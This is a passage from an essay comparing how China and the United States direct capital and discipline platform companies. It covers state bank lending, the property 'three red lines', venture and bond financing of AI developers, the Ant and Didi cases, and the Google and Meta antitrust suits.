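Secrecy also biases the evidence. Chinese officials publicise orders that worked and keep quarrels among leaders private, so the system can look more unified than it is. American politicians and companies fight in public and reporters cover the fights, so a government that is getting most of what it wants may look paralysed.

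Neither China nor the United States is completely open or completely secretive. Chen and colleagues learned about Chinese officials from public websites. In the United States, outsiders learned how much Google paid Apple only because the government sued Google.

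## State banks, capital markets and the choice of which technologies get built

A chip factory or a large data centre costs more than most companies have, so the people who can fund it have a good deal of control over whether anyone builds it. In China they usually work for state-owned banks, while in the United States they are more often investors who buy shares and bonds.

Bank loans in yuan made up 59.5 per cent of all the money that Chinese companies, households and governments had raised as of the end of October 2026, according to the People's Bank of China's *2026年10月金融统计数据报告* (2026) ("Financial statistics report for October 2026"). Government bonds made up 22.7 per cent, corporate bonds 7.9 per cent and shares 2.7 per cent. SIFMA (2026), the trade association of American securities firms, reports that shares and bonds provided 81.2 per cent of the financing of American non-financial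 companies in 2025.

The two sets of figures measure different things, because the Chinese total includes households and governments. Company debt is easier to compare. Bonds make up 77.5 per cent of American non-financial companies' debt. Chinese companies and public institutions had about 199 trillion yuan of loans in September, according to the Shanghai Securities News, and companies had about 37 trillion yuan of bonds in October. Bonds were therefore only about 16 per cent of the total.

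Bonds and shares provided about 53 per cent of China's new financing in the first ten months of 2026. Xinhua's *China's yuan loans grow 11.42 trln yuan in first 10 months* (2026) presents this as a sign of diversity. It is weak evidence that China is moving towards the American pattern, because governments raised about three-quarters of the bond and share money by selling bonds, and companies' share sales were 2 per cent of new financing.

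### How the party-state directs credit

The Chinese state's power over lending starts with ownership. At the end of March 2024, the finance ministry held 31 per cent of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank, and Central Huijin, a state investment company, held another 35 per cent, according to ICBC's *Particulars of Shareholding of the Top 10 Ordinary Shareholders of the Bank*. ICBC's shares are publicly traded, but private shareholders cannot outvote those two.

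The state also decides how much the banks can grow. Safety rules require a bank to back its loans with a certain amount of shareholders' money, so a bank that sells new shares can lend more. Xinhua's *Major Chinese financial enterprises announce plans to boost core capital* (2026) reports that in September ICBC and the Agricultural Bank of China arranged to sell up to 260 billion yuan of shares to the finance ministry and the state tobacco company. The finance ministry can buy the shares even if the extra lending would not make money, which would concern a private investor.

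Provincial and city governments own many of the smaller banks. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, these governments put more than 500 billion yuan into small regional banks between 2020 and 2025, partly because ownership rules restrict private investors.

The Party chooses the people who run the banks. *Translating Market Socialism with Chinese Characteristics into Sustained Prosperity* (Fan, Morck and Yeung, 2012) describes how the Party's Organization Department manages senior promotions in the major banks, the agencies that regulate them and the state companies that borrow from them. An official might leave a ministry for a bank, become a provincial governor and later run a different bank. Americans also move between Wall Street and the Treasury, as the paper points out, but no single office in Washington manages their promotions in both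 places. A Chinese banker who hopes to govern a province therefore has a reason to lend to whatever the Party favours, even if the bank earns less.

China's financial authorities can tell banks how much to lend and to whom without issuing a regulation, through informal instructions called window guidance. The central bank has relied on window guidance since 1998, when it gave up a plan that had fixed the state banks' lending directly. The instructions often contain a quota, such as a maximum for new mortgages, and leave each bank some freedom over how to meet it.

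The central bank also makes favoured lending cheaper through relending, in which it lends to commercial banks at a low rate if they pass the money on to particular kinds of borrower. In September 2026 it added 200 billion yuan to the amount available for technology, according to Xinhua's *China's yuan loans increase by 11.52 trln yuan in Jan.-Sept. period* (2026). ICBC told shareholders in its report for the first half of the year that it had used relending and increased credit in "policy-supported areas".

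Three policy banks make loans that a commercial bank would find hard to justify. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, says the government created them in 1994 to take over state-directed spending from the four big commercial banks. One specialises in development projects, one in foreign trade and one in agriculture. The central bank lends them long-term money, and in September it cut the interest rate from 1.75 to 1.5 per cent.

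Loans suit a business with a steady income, which a new chip designer may not have for years. Governments therefore buy shares too, largely through government guidance funds, which combine public money with money from state firms and private investors. Oxford University Press' *China's state-led financialization for tech supremacy* counts 2,086 active funds in 2023, with more than $1.8 trillion between them. The national chip fund alone has a target of about $96 billion. Two state investment companies, Guoxin and Chengtong, own small stakes in a wide range of listed firms, much as the American fund manager BlackRock does, but choose those stakes to suit industrial policy.

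### One instruction to 38 banks

*The Implementation of Central Bank Policy in China* (Habib, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this machinery gives Beijing complete control of lending. House prices had been rising by about 11 per cent a year, and in March 2017 the central bank privately told banks to slow their mortgage lending. The paper compares the terms that 38 banks offered in 15 large cities in the last three months of 2016 with those they offered from March to May 2017.

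Banks owned by the central government raised the deposit they required from home buyers by about one percentage point more than other banks did, a modest difference given that the average deposit was 29 per cent. Central government banks responded most strongly when their chief executives had previously worked at the central bank or the finance ministry. Provincial and city banks responded least when their executives had worked in other ministries or in local government. In neighbourhoods where the banks that responded most strongly had many branches, prices rose more slowly and people bought fewer homes.

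City governments had an obvious reason to delay, because they depended on income from land and the whole country would share the cost of a crash. Habib and colleagues describe the executives' backgrounds as membership of Party factions, but a former central banker may simply have understood the danger better. Only five of the 38 executives came from the less obedient group, so the finding about that group rests on few people.

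Shareholders evidently disliked the policy, because listed banks' share prices fell relative to what the wider market would predict around the announcements of late 2016 and March 2017. The banks tightened their terms anyway, which is good evidence that officials prevail over private shareholders when the two disagree. Officials in Beijing had less success against city officials.

### The limits on property developers

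Three years later the central government tried something much stricter. On 20 August 2020 officials met developers in Beijing and described limits that they would test on 12 large companies, including Evergrande, Sunac and Country Garden, according to Caixin Global (2020). BOFIT (2021) explains the limits, which became known as the "three red lines":

1. Liabilities could not exceed 70 per cent of assets. Caixin Global notes that this left out homes sold before completion.
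2. Debt had to be smaller than shareholders' equity.
3. Short-term debt could not exceed cash on hand.

A developer that stayed within all three red lines could increase its debt by up to 15 per cent in a year, according to BloombergQuint's *What China's Three Red Lines Mean for Property Firms*. Developers in the worst category could not increase their debt at all. Liu, in the South China Morning Post, cites a state-owned newspaper's estimate that one in five of the biggest developers would lose access to new bank loans.

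Developers, banks and speculators expected the government to back down, according to *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis* (2026), presumably because it had relaxed earlier restrictions. Some developers told Jim (2020), a Reuters reporter, that companies were rushing to move debt off their balance sheets. But the government extended the limits to all developers in January 2021.

It also put a ceiling on the banks. An order from the PBC and CBIRC (2020), the central bank and the banking regulator, limited this ratio at every Chinese bank:

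property loan ratio = property loans ÷ all yuan loans

Ceilings varied with bank size. Banks over their ceiling by two percentage points or less had two years to comply, and those further over had four. Regulators could make a bank that missed its deadline hold more capital. Lee, also in the South China Morning Post, mentions a report that officials had separately told large banks to keep property below 30 per cent of their new loans.

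Suppose a bank's ceiling for property loans is 40 per cent of its total lending, and it has lent 1,000 billion yuan, 420 billion of it for property. It could comply by cutting its property loans by about 33 billion. It could also keep them all and lend another 50 billion to other customers, because 420 is 40 per cent of 1,050. The second option lets the bank grow, so the ceiling gave bankers a reason to look for borrowers outside property. Manufacturers in industries that the Party wanted to expand were a natural choice.

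Evergrande defaulted in 2021 and went into liquidation in early 2024. Officials had begun to relax limits on property lending and developers' borrowing well before the liquidation. MNI's *Chinese Banks Told To Relax Loans For Developers, Buyers* describes how branches of the central bank verbally told banks they could ease their property quotas. In December 2021 regulators stopped counting money that developers borrowed to take over other developers toward their borrowing limits. Central Banking's *China set to ease borrowing limits for ‘high-quality’ developers* describes a January 2023 plan that raised the limits for about 30 of the sounder companies.

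Lending has moved in the direction the government wanted. In the first nine months of 2026, property loans fell by 1.9 trillion yuan, while longer-term loans to industry grew by nearly 1.5 trillion, according to central bank figures in *2026年三季度末江西金融机构各项贷款余额283.44万亿元 同比增长4.8%* (2026). The Shanghai Securities News reports that loans to small technology companies rose by 20.1 per cent in a year and loans to property developers fell by 9.1 per cent. Property still accounts for 50 trillion yuan of loans, compared with 28 trillion of longer-term lending to industry, so even a state that owns the banks needs many years to change the mix of their existing loans.

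The side effects included the long slump in home buyers' confidence and more involution, as local governments turned to factories to replace lost income from land. Cheap loans to industry were one of several causes of the excess capacity.

The slump might have come without the red lines, though officials probably did choose its timing. They had been worrying about a property bubble since at least 2016, and a later crash could have been worse. They also found it much easier to stop borrowing than to restart it, because they could order banks to offer mortgages but families still had to want them. In October 2026 the interest rate on new mortgages was about 3.1 per cent, yet households had repaid 1.46 trillion yuan more than they had borrowed since January.

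### How American investors choose

No American official has comparable authority over lending, so the choice of technologies depends more on what different kinds of investor are looking for.

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies with money that pension funds, universities and rich families entrust to them for about ten years. The partners who run each fund pick the companies. A fund that puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups might need to turn its $100 million into $300 million. If ten fail and nine only return the original $5 million, the fund's shares in the last one have to be worth $255 million, or 51 times what it paid. A partner in this fund may therefore turn down a useful business that is almost certain to double in value and back one that will probably fail but could become enormous. Software companies can often grow that much because they can sell another copy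 at hardly any cost, but a company with a better way to make cement usually can't.

Founders who sell shares to the public can keep control by holding shares with extra votes, as Google's founders did. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has a majority of the votes, so other shareholders who dislike his plans can sell their shares but cannot stop him. He has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality against the wishes of many investors. This is a problem for the idea that capital markets make the decisions in the West, because Zuckerberg made this one and hardly anybody else had a say in it.

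Index funds buy shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to its market value. Their managers do not consider whether a technology is a good idea, and they cannot sell their shares in a company they think is making a mistake unless it drops off the list. They do vote at shareholders' meetings, and the largest three, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together have a big share of the votes in most large American companies. SIFMA reports that 58 per cent of American households owned shares in 2022, either directly or through funds. Most people who own shares through funds have never voted on what the companies should build.

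Bond buyers are more cautious than shareholders. They receive fixed interest, so they gain little if a company becomes enormous and may lose a great deal if it fails. They charge more interest when they have doubts, and they look for steady income or assets they could sell. A company with neither has to raise money by selling shares.

Companies with large profits may not need any of these investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to spend about $700 billion between them in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, and much of that came from their existing businesses. But spending has grown so large that even very profitable companies are asking investors for more money. ICR's *1H 2026 Equity Capital Markets Review* (2026) reports that Alphabet raised a record $44.75 billion from new shares in the first half of the year, and SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised $86 billion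 when it first sold shares to the public.

Worldwide, companies' sales of shares and bonds connected with AI nearly doubled to $1.5 trillion, according to the investment firm iCapital.

| | Connected with AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares sold** | $394 billion, more than four times as much as before | $301 billion, a fall |
| **Bonds sold** | $1.1 trillion, a rise of 61% | $2.2 trillion, a fall |

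AI accounts for well over half of the money from new shares and a third of the money from new bonds. Some other businesses may have gone without funding because investors preferred AI, or they may have needed less. These figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that thousands of independent investors can concentrate on one technology about as heavily as a planning ministry might, without being told to.

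### Raising money for one AI developer

To see how the systems differ, suppose the same developer operated in each. It has excellent researchers and a promising model but little revenue, and it needs several billion dollars' worth of computing.

In the United States, an AI company would probably raise money from venture funds first, then from a large technology company. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Next, the company might sign a long contract with a cloud provider, which would use the contract to reassure bond buyers when it borrows to build the data centre. Once the AI company has enough revenue, it can sell shares to the public.

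A Chinese developer might also begin with private investors, or with a city's guidance fund, which would often want it to open an office there. A state bank could then lend it money borrowed through the central bank's relending program. The developer could list its shares in Shanghai or Hong Kong. It would also have to buy or rent chips.

| What the developer needs | Who could refuse in the United States, and why | Who could refuse in China, and why |
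|---|---|---|
| First investors | Venture partners who doubt that it can become very large | Private funds, for the same reason, and guidance funds if it does not suit local plans |
| Loans or bonds | Lenders who doubt that it can repay | State banks with the same doubts, or with instructions to favour other borrowers |
| A share listing | Investors who think the price is too high, and regulators if its disclosures are defective | The same people, and officials who object to the business, as they did with Ant |
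| Advanced chips | Suppliers with better customers | The American government through export controls, and the Chinese government if it wants the company to buy domestic chips |

An American developer turned down by ten venture funds can try an eleventh. No single investor can stop the company, because that takes a general loss of confidence. Developers in China can also approach many funds and banks, and cities compete to attract AI companies, but one decision in Beijing can close most of these routes at once.

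Chips seem to be a bigger obstacle than money for the leading Chinese laboratories. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the laboratories have to scramble to rent or smuggle the chips they need, and he estimates that the best American models are six to nine months ahead. More relending would not solve the chip shortage. Chinese officials could lift their own restrictions on buying chips, but they have little influence over American restrictions.

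Anthropic has gone through all the American stages of financing. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. Within a week the shares had fallen below that price, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune. Investors had plenty of reasons to refuse, because the company's securities filing at the start of November disclosed an operating loss of $567 million, third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

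At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover those commitments. It therefore has to keep growing quickly, which affects who controls it. In 2023 it set up a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, and gave it the power to choose, in time, most of the directors, so that the directors could put safety ahead of profit. But the company has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers. If its directors thought its next model was dangerous, they would find it much harder to slow down than the directors of a company with few debts would, even if no shareholder objected. Nobody forced them to sign the contracts, though they may reasonably have feared that a rival would take the computing capacity instead.

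### Private money in China and public money in America

Chinese AI does not depend entirely on the state for funding. DeepSeek began in 2023 with money from a hedge fund that its founder ran. Two other developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, each raised more than $500 million by listing shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's earlier investors included private technology companies and funds owned by Chinese cities. These sums are small compared with what Anthropic has raised, but some of the money came from investors who wanted a profit and were free to refuse.

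Chinese lenders also exercise some judgement. About half of small and medium-sized technology firms in China had a bank loan in September; the rest either did not want one or could not get one. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that exaggerated their use of AI lost a borrowing advantage. The result was almost unchanged when the researchers excluded property companies, whose credit the red lines had squeezed. Lenders therefore seem to have made some effort to distinguish real AI projects from exaggerated claims, even though the Party has told everyone to support the industry.

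The American government also directs more capital than one would expect in a free market. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion in grants for companies that build chip factories in the United States. Tariffs work less directly, by making imports more expensive, which can make a domestic factory worth building when it would otherwise have lost money.

The second Trump administration has gone further by taking shares in companies. It paid $8.9 billion for a stake in Intel using grants that officials had already awarded but not yet paid out, so Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to receive anyway. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years.

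The US government got control over US Steel without buying an ordinary stake. Before it let the Japanese company Nippon Steel take over the firm in June 2025, it obtained a "golden share" that allows the president to veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. This is closer to Chinese practice than the Intel deal, because a politician can overrule the owners on what to make and where.

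These deals are still small next to China's system. The US government's investment in Intel was about 1 per cent of what the five technology companies planned to spend in 2026. China's finance ministry can put almost twice as much as the Intel investment into a single bank, which can then lend out many times what it received. China's leaders can also promote a helpful banker to provincial governor, while Washington cannot appoint state governors. But a president can buy stakes in companies without a vote in Congress. Earlier presidents rarely used this power outside wars and financial crises, and it would be easy to use again.

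### Bad loans and bubbles

Both ways of choosing waste a lot of money. In China the clearest case is state banks' lending to state companies in the 1990s, which kept loss-making firms alive because they provided jobs. *China's Financial Sector Reforms and Their Impact on Its Economy* (RSIS, 2024) cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that between 23 and 42 per cent of the loans at the four big banks had gone bad by the end of 2001. The government moved many of these loans to special companies and put about $60 billion of new capital into the banks. The Cato Institute pointed out that in the mid-2010s state firms still received about half of all business loans, though they produced only a third of the country's output. Some of that gap is reasonable, because railways and power stations need more capital than restaurants do.

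An economy loses output when workers and machines are in factories where they add less than they would elsewhere. In 2009 the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow compared manufacturers in China and the United States, and estimated that Chinese industry could have been 30 to 50 per cent more productive if it had distributed labour and capital as well as American industry did. Mistakes in factories' accounts can look like misallocation, so the true figure may be lower. Lin William Cong and colleagues later studied the lending boom that the Chinese government ordered in 2009 after the global financial crisis. They found that state-owned and less productive firms received a disproportionate share of the new credit, which reversed several years of improvement in how capital was allocated.

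In 2025 three IMF economists produced a much smaller estimate, calculating that industrial policy cost China about 4 per cent of GDP a year and reduced productivity by about 1.2 per cent. They measured the effect of particular policies, whereas Hsieh and Klenow measured every kind of distortion, so the two results do not conflict. The Party could also accept the smaller estimate and argue that independence in semiconductors is worth a 1.2 per cent loss of productivity. Productivity figures cannot show whether that is right, because they do not measure the value of independence.

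American investors waste money in a different way, by rushing into the same industry together. In the late 1990s they financed far more internet companies and fibre-optic cable than anyone could use, and the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them the shares later fell by 40 per cent or more. A boom is therefore a reason to worry, but in nearly half of the cases the investors who looked reckless did not suffer such a crash.

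Some of the excess is also useful. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found in 2013 that start-ups which first raised venture money during a boom were more likely to go bankrupt than others, but those that went public were worth more and had more patents. Investors seem to take greater risks when money is plentiful, and a few of those risks produce important technologies that a careful banker would not have funded. China's price wars have also been useful, because they have made electric cars cheap.

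Investment booms differ in who bears the losses when they fail. When the internet boom ended, most of the losses fell on shareholders, who had chosen to take the risk. When American mortgage lending collapsed in 2008, taxpayers rescued the banks, much as Chinese taxpayers had a few years earlier. The AI boom began mostly with shareholders' money and companies' own profits, but bond buyers are now lending to it on a large scale. They include insurers and pension funds, which invest for people who never chose to bet on AI. If American officials came to think the boom had gone too far, they could not restrict AI companies' borrowing as Chinese officials restricted property developers' borrowing with the "three red lines". The Federal Reserve could raise interest rates, but that would also make borrowing more expensive for home buyers and small businesses across the country.

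## How China and the United States have disciplined platform companies

The largest platform companies earn so much cash that limits on bank loans would hardly affect them. When Chinese officials decided to restrain these companies in 2020, they instead used their powers over share sales, competition and data, whereas American officials have mostly had to sue.

### From Ant to Didi

Chinese regulators had left consumer internet companies largely alone for about ten years before they stopped Ant's share sale. Angela Zhang, who wrote *High Wire*, calls this period a honeymoon in *China's Tech Tightrope*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The government's internet filters also kept out most American competitors. Zhang thinks Chinese companies would have beaten the Americans in China even without the filters, but she blames light regulation for leaving Alibaba and Tencent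 so far ahead of the other Chinese companies.

There were some warning signs before the halt in November 2020. *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson, 2023) notes that regulators reportedly began looking into Alibaba, which Jack Ma had also founded, that July. In September the cabinet issued trial rules requiring diversified financial groups to register as financial holding companies. On 24 October Ma told a conference in Shanghai that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality, and criticised the regulators. The share sale was halted ten days later.

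Zhang told The Cognitive Revolution that the speech contributed but that the financial regulators' quarrel with Ant mattered more. The sale would have valued Ant at $320 billion, more than the bank JPMorgan, and Ma controlled over half of Ant. The company had dropped "Financial" from its name and presented itself as a technology company, although it arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. It kept only about 2 per cent of those loans on its own books, so banks bore most of the risk. Draft rules published the day before the halt would have made online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of any loan they made jointly with a bank, so Ant would have needed about fifteen times as much of its own money for each loan.

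Regulators in any country might have worried about this risk. But Ant had disclosed the figures in August, and Chinese securities officials approved the share sale less than two weeks before the exchange stopped it. The risk was a better reason for stricter rules than for stopping the sale so late.

In December the Politburo promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", and the market regulator opened a formal case against Alibaba. On 10 April 2021 the regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019, for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. Alibaba accepted the fine, and its shares rose about 6 per cent on the next trading day because investors thought the worst was over.

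They were wrong. In October the regulator fined the food delivery company Meituan for a similar practice, bringing the two companies' fines to $3.3 billion, according to Zhang. Officials also blocked or restricted some of Tencent's mergers, limited children's gaming, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, informally asked Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company, to postpone a share sale in New York until the company had dealt with concerns about data security. Didi went ahead and raised $4.4 billion on 30 June 2021. Two days later the agency announced a cybersecurity review, and within the week it had ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the following month the agency fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

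Zhang doubts that the review had a sound legal basis. The rules then in force dealt with companies that bought insecure equipment, and officials had never applied them to a share listing. The agency later rewrote the rules to cover foreign listings. Companies can challenge a penalty under Chinese law, but Zhang says they almost never confront the government directly. She also says that posts in the Chinese media called Didi's president a traitor and pointed out that the company's data could show which ministries were busy and when. The public heard far more of this than of Didi's side, so popular support for the campaign is weak evidence of what people would have thought after a fair argument.

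Johnson thinks the single purpose of all these cases was to restore the Party's authority wherever private business had grown quickly. He finds Party organisations inside Alibaba and Ant, and concludes that such firms are no longer private in any meaningful sense. That conclusion goes too far, because Didi ignored an agency close to the Party leadership, and Alibaba later joined a food delivery price war that officials had to restrain.

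### The retreat

By March 2022 China's technology giants had lost $2 trillion in market value since their peak in early 2021, according to Zhang. That month Vice-Premier Liu He promised market-friendly policies, and the most intense phase of the campaign ended after about eighteen months.

Individual cases took longer to settle. In January 2023 the Cyberspace Administration let Didi sign up new users again, and Ma gave up control of Ant, keeping about 6 per cent of the votes. In July financial regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan ($984 million) and said that platform companies had corrected most of their main financial problems. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of the value it had expected in 2020.

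On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in Beijing. Zhang told The Cognitive Revolution that the guest list showed which industries Xi valued. Most guests came from AI, electric vehicles, clean energy and robotics, and the founder of the telecoms company Huawei also attended. She expected the government to leave online shops and video games alone because the country needed the jobs, but she did not expect it to let another entrepreneur build a financial business like Ant's.

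### The dynamic pyramid

Zhang explains these swings with a model she calls the dynamic pyramid. Its four levels, from top to bottom, are Xi and the other top leaders, the regulators, the firms, and the merchants, drivers and shoppers who depend on the platforms. The United States and Europe have the same four groups, but a Chinese regulator is subordinate to the leadership and has little reason to answer to anyone else. Zhang calls this arrangement *hierarchy*, the swings between lax and severe regulation *volatility*, and the damage they do to confidence in the rules *fragility*.

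The cycle runs roughly as follows.

1. The leaders want growth and jobs. Regulators look to them for signals and see none in favour of restraining platforms, so an official who acted anyway would run a risk for little reward.
2. Problems build up. Merchants and drivers complain, but censors keep many of the complaints from spreading.
3. A company becomes large enough to alarm the leaders, who signal that they want it restrained.
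4. Every agency now wants to be seen following the signal. Companies rarely go to court, so the agencies can easily go too far.
5. Investors lose confidence and growth suffers. The leaders send a new signal, and the agencies ease off.

The history of competition law supports the first step. China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, and the regulator found that Alibaba had been forcing merchants to choose between it and rival platforms since 2015. Officials did not open a case until 2020. American agencies also neglect problems for years, but they can sue a company that the president has no opinion about, and a judge can stop them if they overreach.

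Yeo's review of *High Wire* describes the last step a little differently, with the loss of market confidence giving the party-state a reason to intervene again. In 2022 that intervention was a retreat, though the leadership ordered it from the top as well.

There are two other explanations for the campaign. Zhang cites the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, who thought that the leadership wanted to give officials a chance to prove their loyalty and competence before the Party congress of October 2022. The retreat fits this explanation poorly, because it began seven months before the congress. Other observers believe the government was simply quicker than Western ones to protect the public from monopolies. It had some reason to act, since the richest 1 per cent of Chinese people held 30 per cent of the country's wealth in 2020, but this explanation doesn't account for why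 it had waited so long. Zhang thinks both are partly right, but her model has the advantage of explaining the years of neglect as well as the campaign.

### What the campaign cost

The $2 trillion loss was about 600 times the fines on Alibaba and Meituan, so most of it cannot have come from the fines. Investors feared further unpredictable orders, but they also had other reasons to sell, including zero-Covid, rising American interest rates and a US threat to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Meta lost about three-quarters of its market value between September 2021 and November 2022, although no American regulator had won an order against it. Falling share prices are therefore a poor measure of how much a government has done to a company.

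The effect on new firms is also uncertain. In 2024 the Financial Times reported, using the Chinese database IT Juzi, that entrepreneurs had founded 51,302 start-ups in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023. The real fall was probably smaller, because such databases often add a company only when it seeks funding. The decline also began before the campaign. Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that venture investment in platform businesses fell after China issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021.

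If new firms found it harder to raise money, the campaign may have protected the companies it was meant to restrain. Zhang found that the incumbents kept their position. That is true of the industry as a whole, since Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Didi are still among its leaders. But Alibaba lost a good deal of business to Pinduoduo, a discount shopping site that overtook it in market value in November 2023. The ban on exclusive contracts may have helped Pinduoduo by letting merchants sell on both sites, although Pinduoduo started in 2015 and was already growing quickly before the fine.

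### Trip.com and the 2026 inquiries

The newest Chinese cases look more like ordinary law enforcement. In 2025 hotels complained that Trip.com, the country's leading travel site, was forcing unfair terms on them. The market regulator opened an investigation in January 2026 and announced its decision on 25 July, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). The regulator found that Trip.com had used its control over which hotels customers saw to make some hotels sign exclusive agreements and offer it the lowest price online.

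The regulator confiscated 1.658 billion yuan of illegal gains from Trip.com and fined it another 3.521 billion. The total, 5.179 billion yuan, is about a tenth of the company's 2024 revenue. Trip.com must also refund 122 million yuan it had taken from hotels. It promised to reform and later listed nineteen changes.

This case comes closer than Ant's to Tran's standard for changing course, which is that someone can follow a complaint through to a correction. The hotels complained, an authority investigated, and some of them should get money back. However, the account comes from Xinhua, the state news agency, and the correction is not complete until the hotels' position improves. Xinhua cites a trade association in Yunnan province, which says that platforms' commissions on small guesthouses have risen from 8–10 per cent to 12–18 per cent. Those commissions would be worth checking in a year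 or two.

On 19 September the regulator's Beijing branch opened inquiries into units of Meituan and Alibaba, and into two other travel companies, Tongcheng and Tujia, on suspicion of unfair competition. All four said they were cooperating, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026). Under Zhang's model, the inquiries could be the start of another severe phase. In 2021, financial, data and education officials all acted against internet companies within months of one another. The travel cases have so far come only from the market regulator, which suggests that the leadership has not sent a similar general signal to officials.

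### Google's payments to be the default

Zhang places China at one end of a scale, where the government has the upper hand over business, and the United States at the other. She told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that Congress had held many hearings about American technology giants without passing a law to discipline them. But prosecutors can act under existing law, and they sued Google under the Sherman Act of 1890. Two federal judges have ruled against the company.

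The search case concerns how Google kept its large lead. By 2020 it handled nearly 90 per cent of American searches, and nearly 95 per cent of those on mobile devices, while Microsoft's Bing had 6 per cent. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) sets out the court's findings. In 2021 Google paid phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion to make its search engine the exclusive default. These agreements covered about half of all searches.

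People can change the default search engine but rarely do. Each search gives Google more data about what people want, which it uses to improve its results. Better results attract more users and more advertising, and Google can spend the extra revenue on the next round of payments. Competitors cannot get enough data to improve, so phone makers have little reason to choose them. Venture capitalists came to regard search as a "no fly zone" for investment.

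In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026), Google vice-president Lee-Anne Mulholland replies that people use Google because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality. Google may be right about the quality, but the court's point was that its payments stopped anyone else from catching up.

Judge Amit Mehta entered his final judgment on 5 December 2025. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but its partners must be free, for example, to change the default every year and to set a different one for private browsing. Google must give qualified competitors, which can include developers of AI chatbots, a single copy of part of its web index and some of its data about users. For five years it must also supply them with search results and advertisements. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for up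 to 40 per cent of its searches, and the limit then falls so that competitors have to build their own. A technical committee helps the government enforce the judgment.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because he thought the link between the offence and such a drastic remedy was too weak. He also refused to ban the payments. He accepted that a ban might stimulate competition but feared it would hurt the companies that receive the money, though he could not be certain. He thought AI companies were now better able to compete with Google than other search engines had been, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

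Vaheesan finds the concern for Apple and Samsung hard to take seriously, given how rich they are. In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*, eight economists, lawyers and technologists make a similar objection, saying the remedy falls short because billions of dollars in payments will continue. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, thinks the remedies can succeed even if Google keeps its lead. If he is right, a better test than Google's market share is whether competitors use the data to build something that people choose.

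Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend some of the remedies. According to MLex (2026), he refused in May because Google would not have to share data and search results for months, so the sharing could not yet be harming it. Google may ask again before the first competitor gets access. By October, Google and the government were arguing over the details, and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government wanted more than the judge had ordered. Both sides' appeals are still pending.

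In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had coerced publishers. Publishers needed Google's advertising exchange to reach large advertisers, and Google would give them full use of it only if they also used its software for selling space on their sites. Her September 2026 order did not break up the company, and it is too early to know whether publishers will switch to competitors' tools. The government still has monopoly trials ahead against Amazon and Apple, as Law360 notes.

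### Meta's changing market

The government's case against Meta shows how delay can affect a verdict. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company, then called Facebook, of illegally keeping a monopoly in social networking by buying two likely competitors, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had examined both purchases at the time and allowed them, but it now wanted Meta to sell the two companies.

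Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case on 18 November 2025. He found that Meta has no monopoly because it competes with YouTube and TikTok (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026 and still maintains that Meta broke the law for more than a decade by buying the competitors it feared (Associated Press, 2026). It also argues that it only had to prove that Meta had a monopoly when the FTC filed the case (MediaPost, *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*). In August, Meta asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026).

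The argument about dates matters because TikTok grew enormously during the case. A defender of the ruling can say that the market solved the problem without the government, and that a break-up ordered in 2021 would have been a mistake. A critic can say that Meta enjoyed its monopoly for years and escaped because the FTC sued eight years after the first purchase and the case then took almost five more to reach a verdict. Waiting until 2020 to sue hurt the FTC's case more than the court's procedures did.

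### The TikTok law

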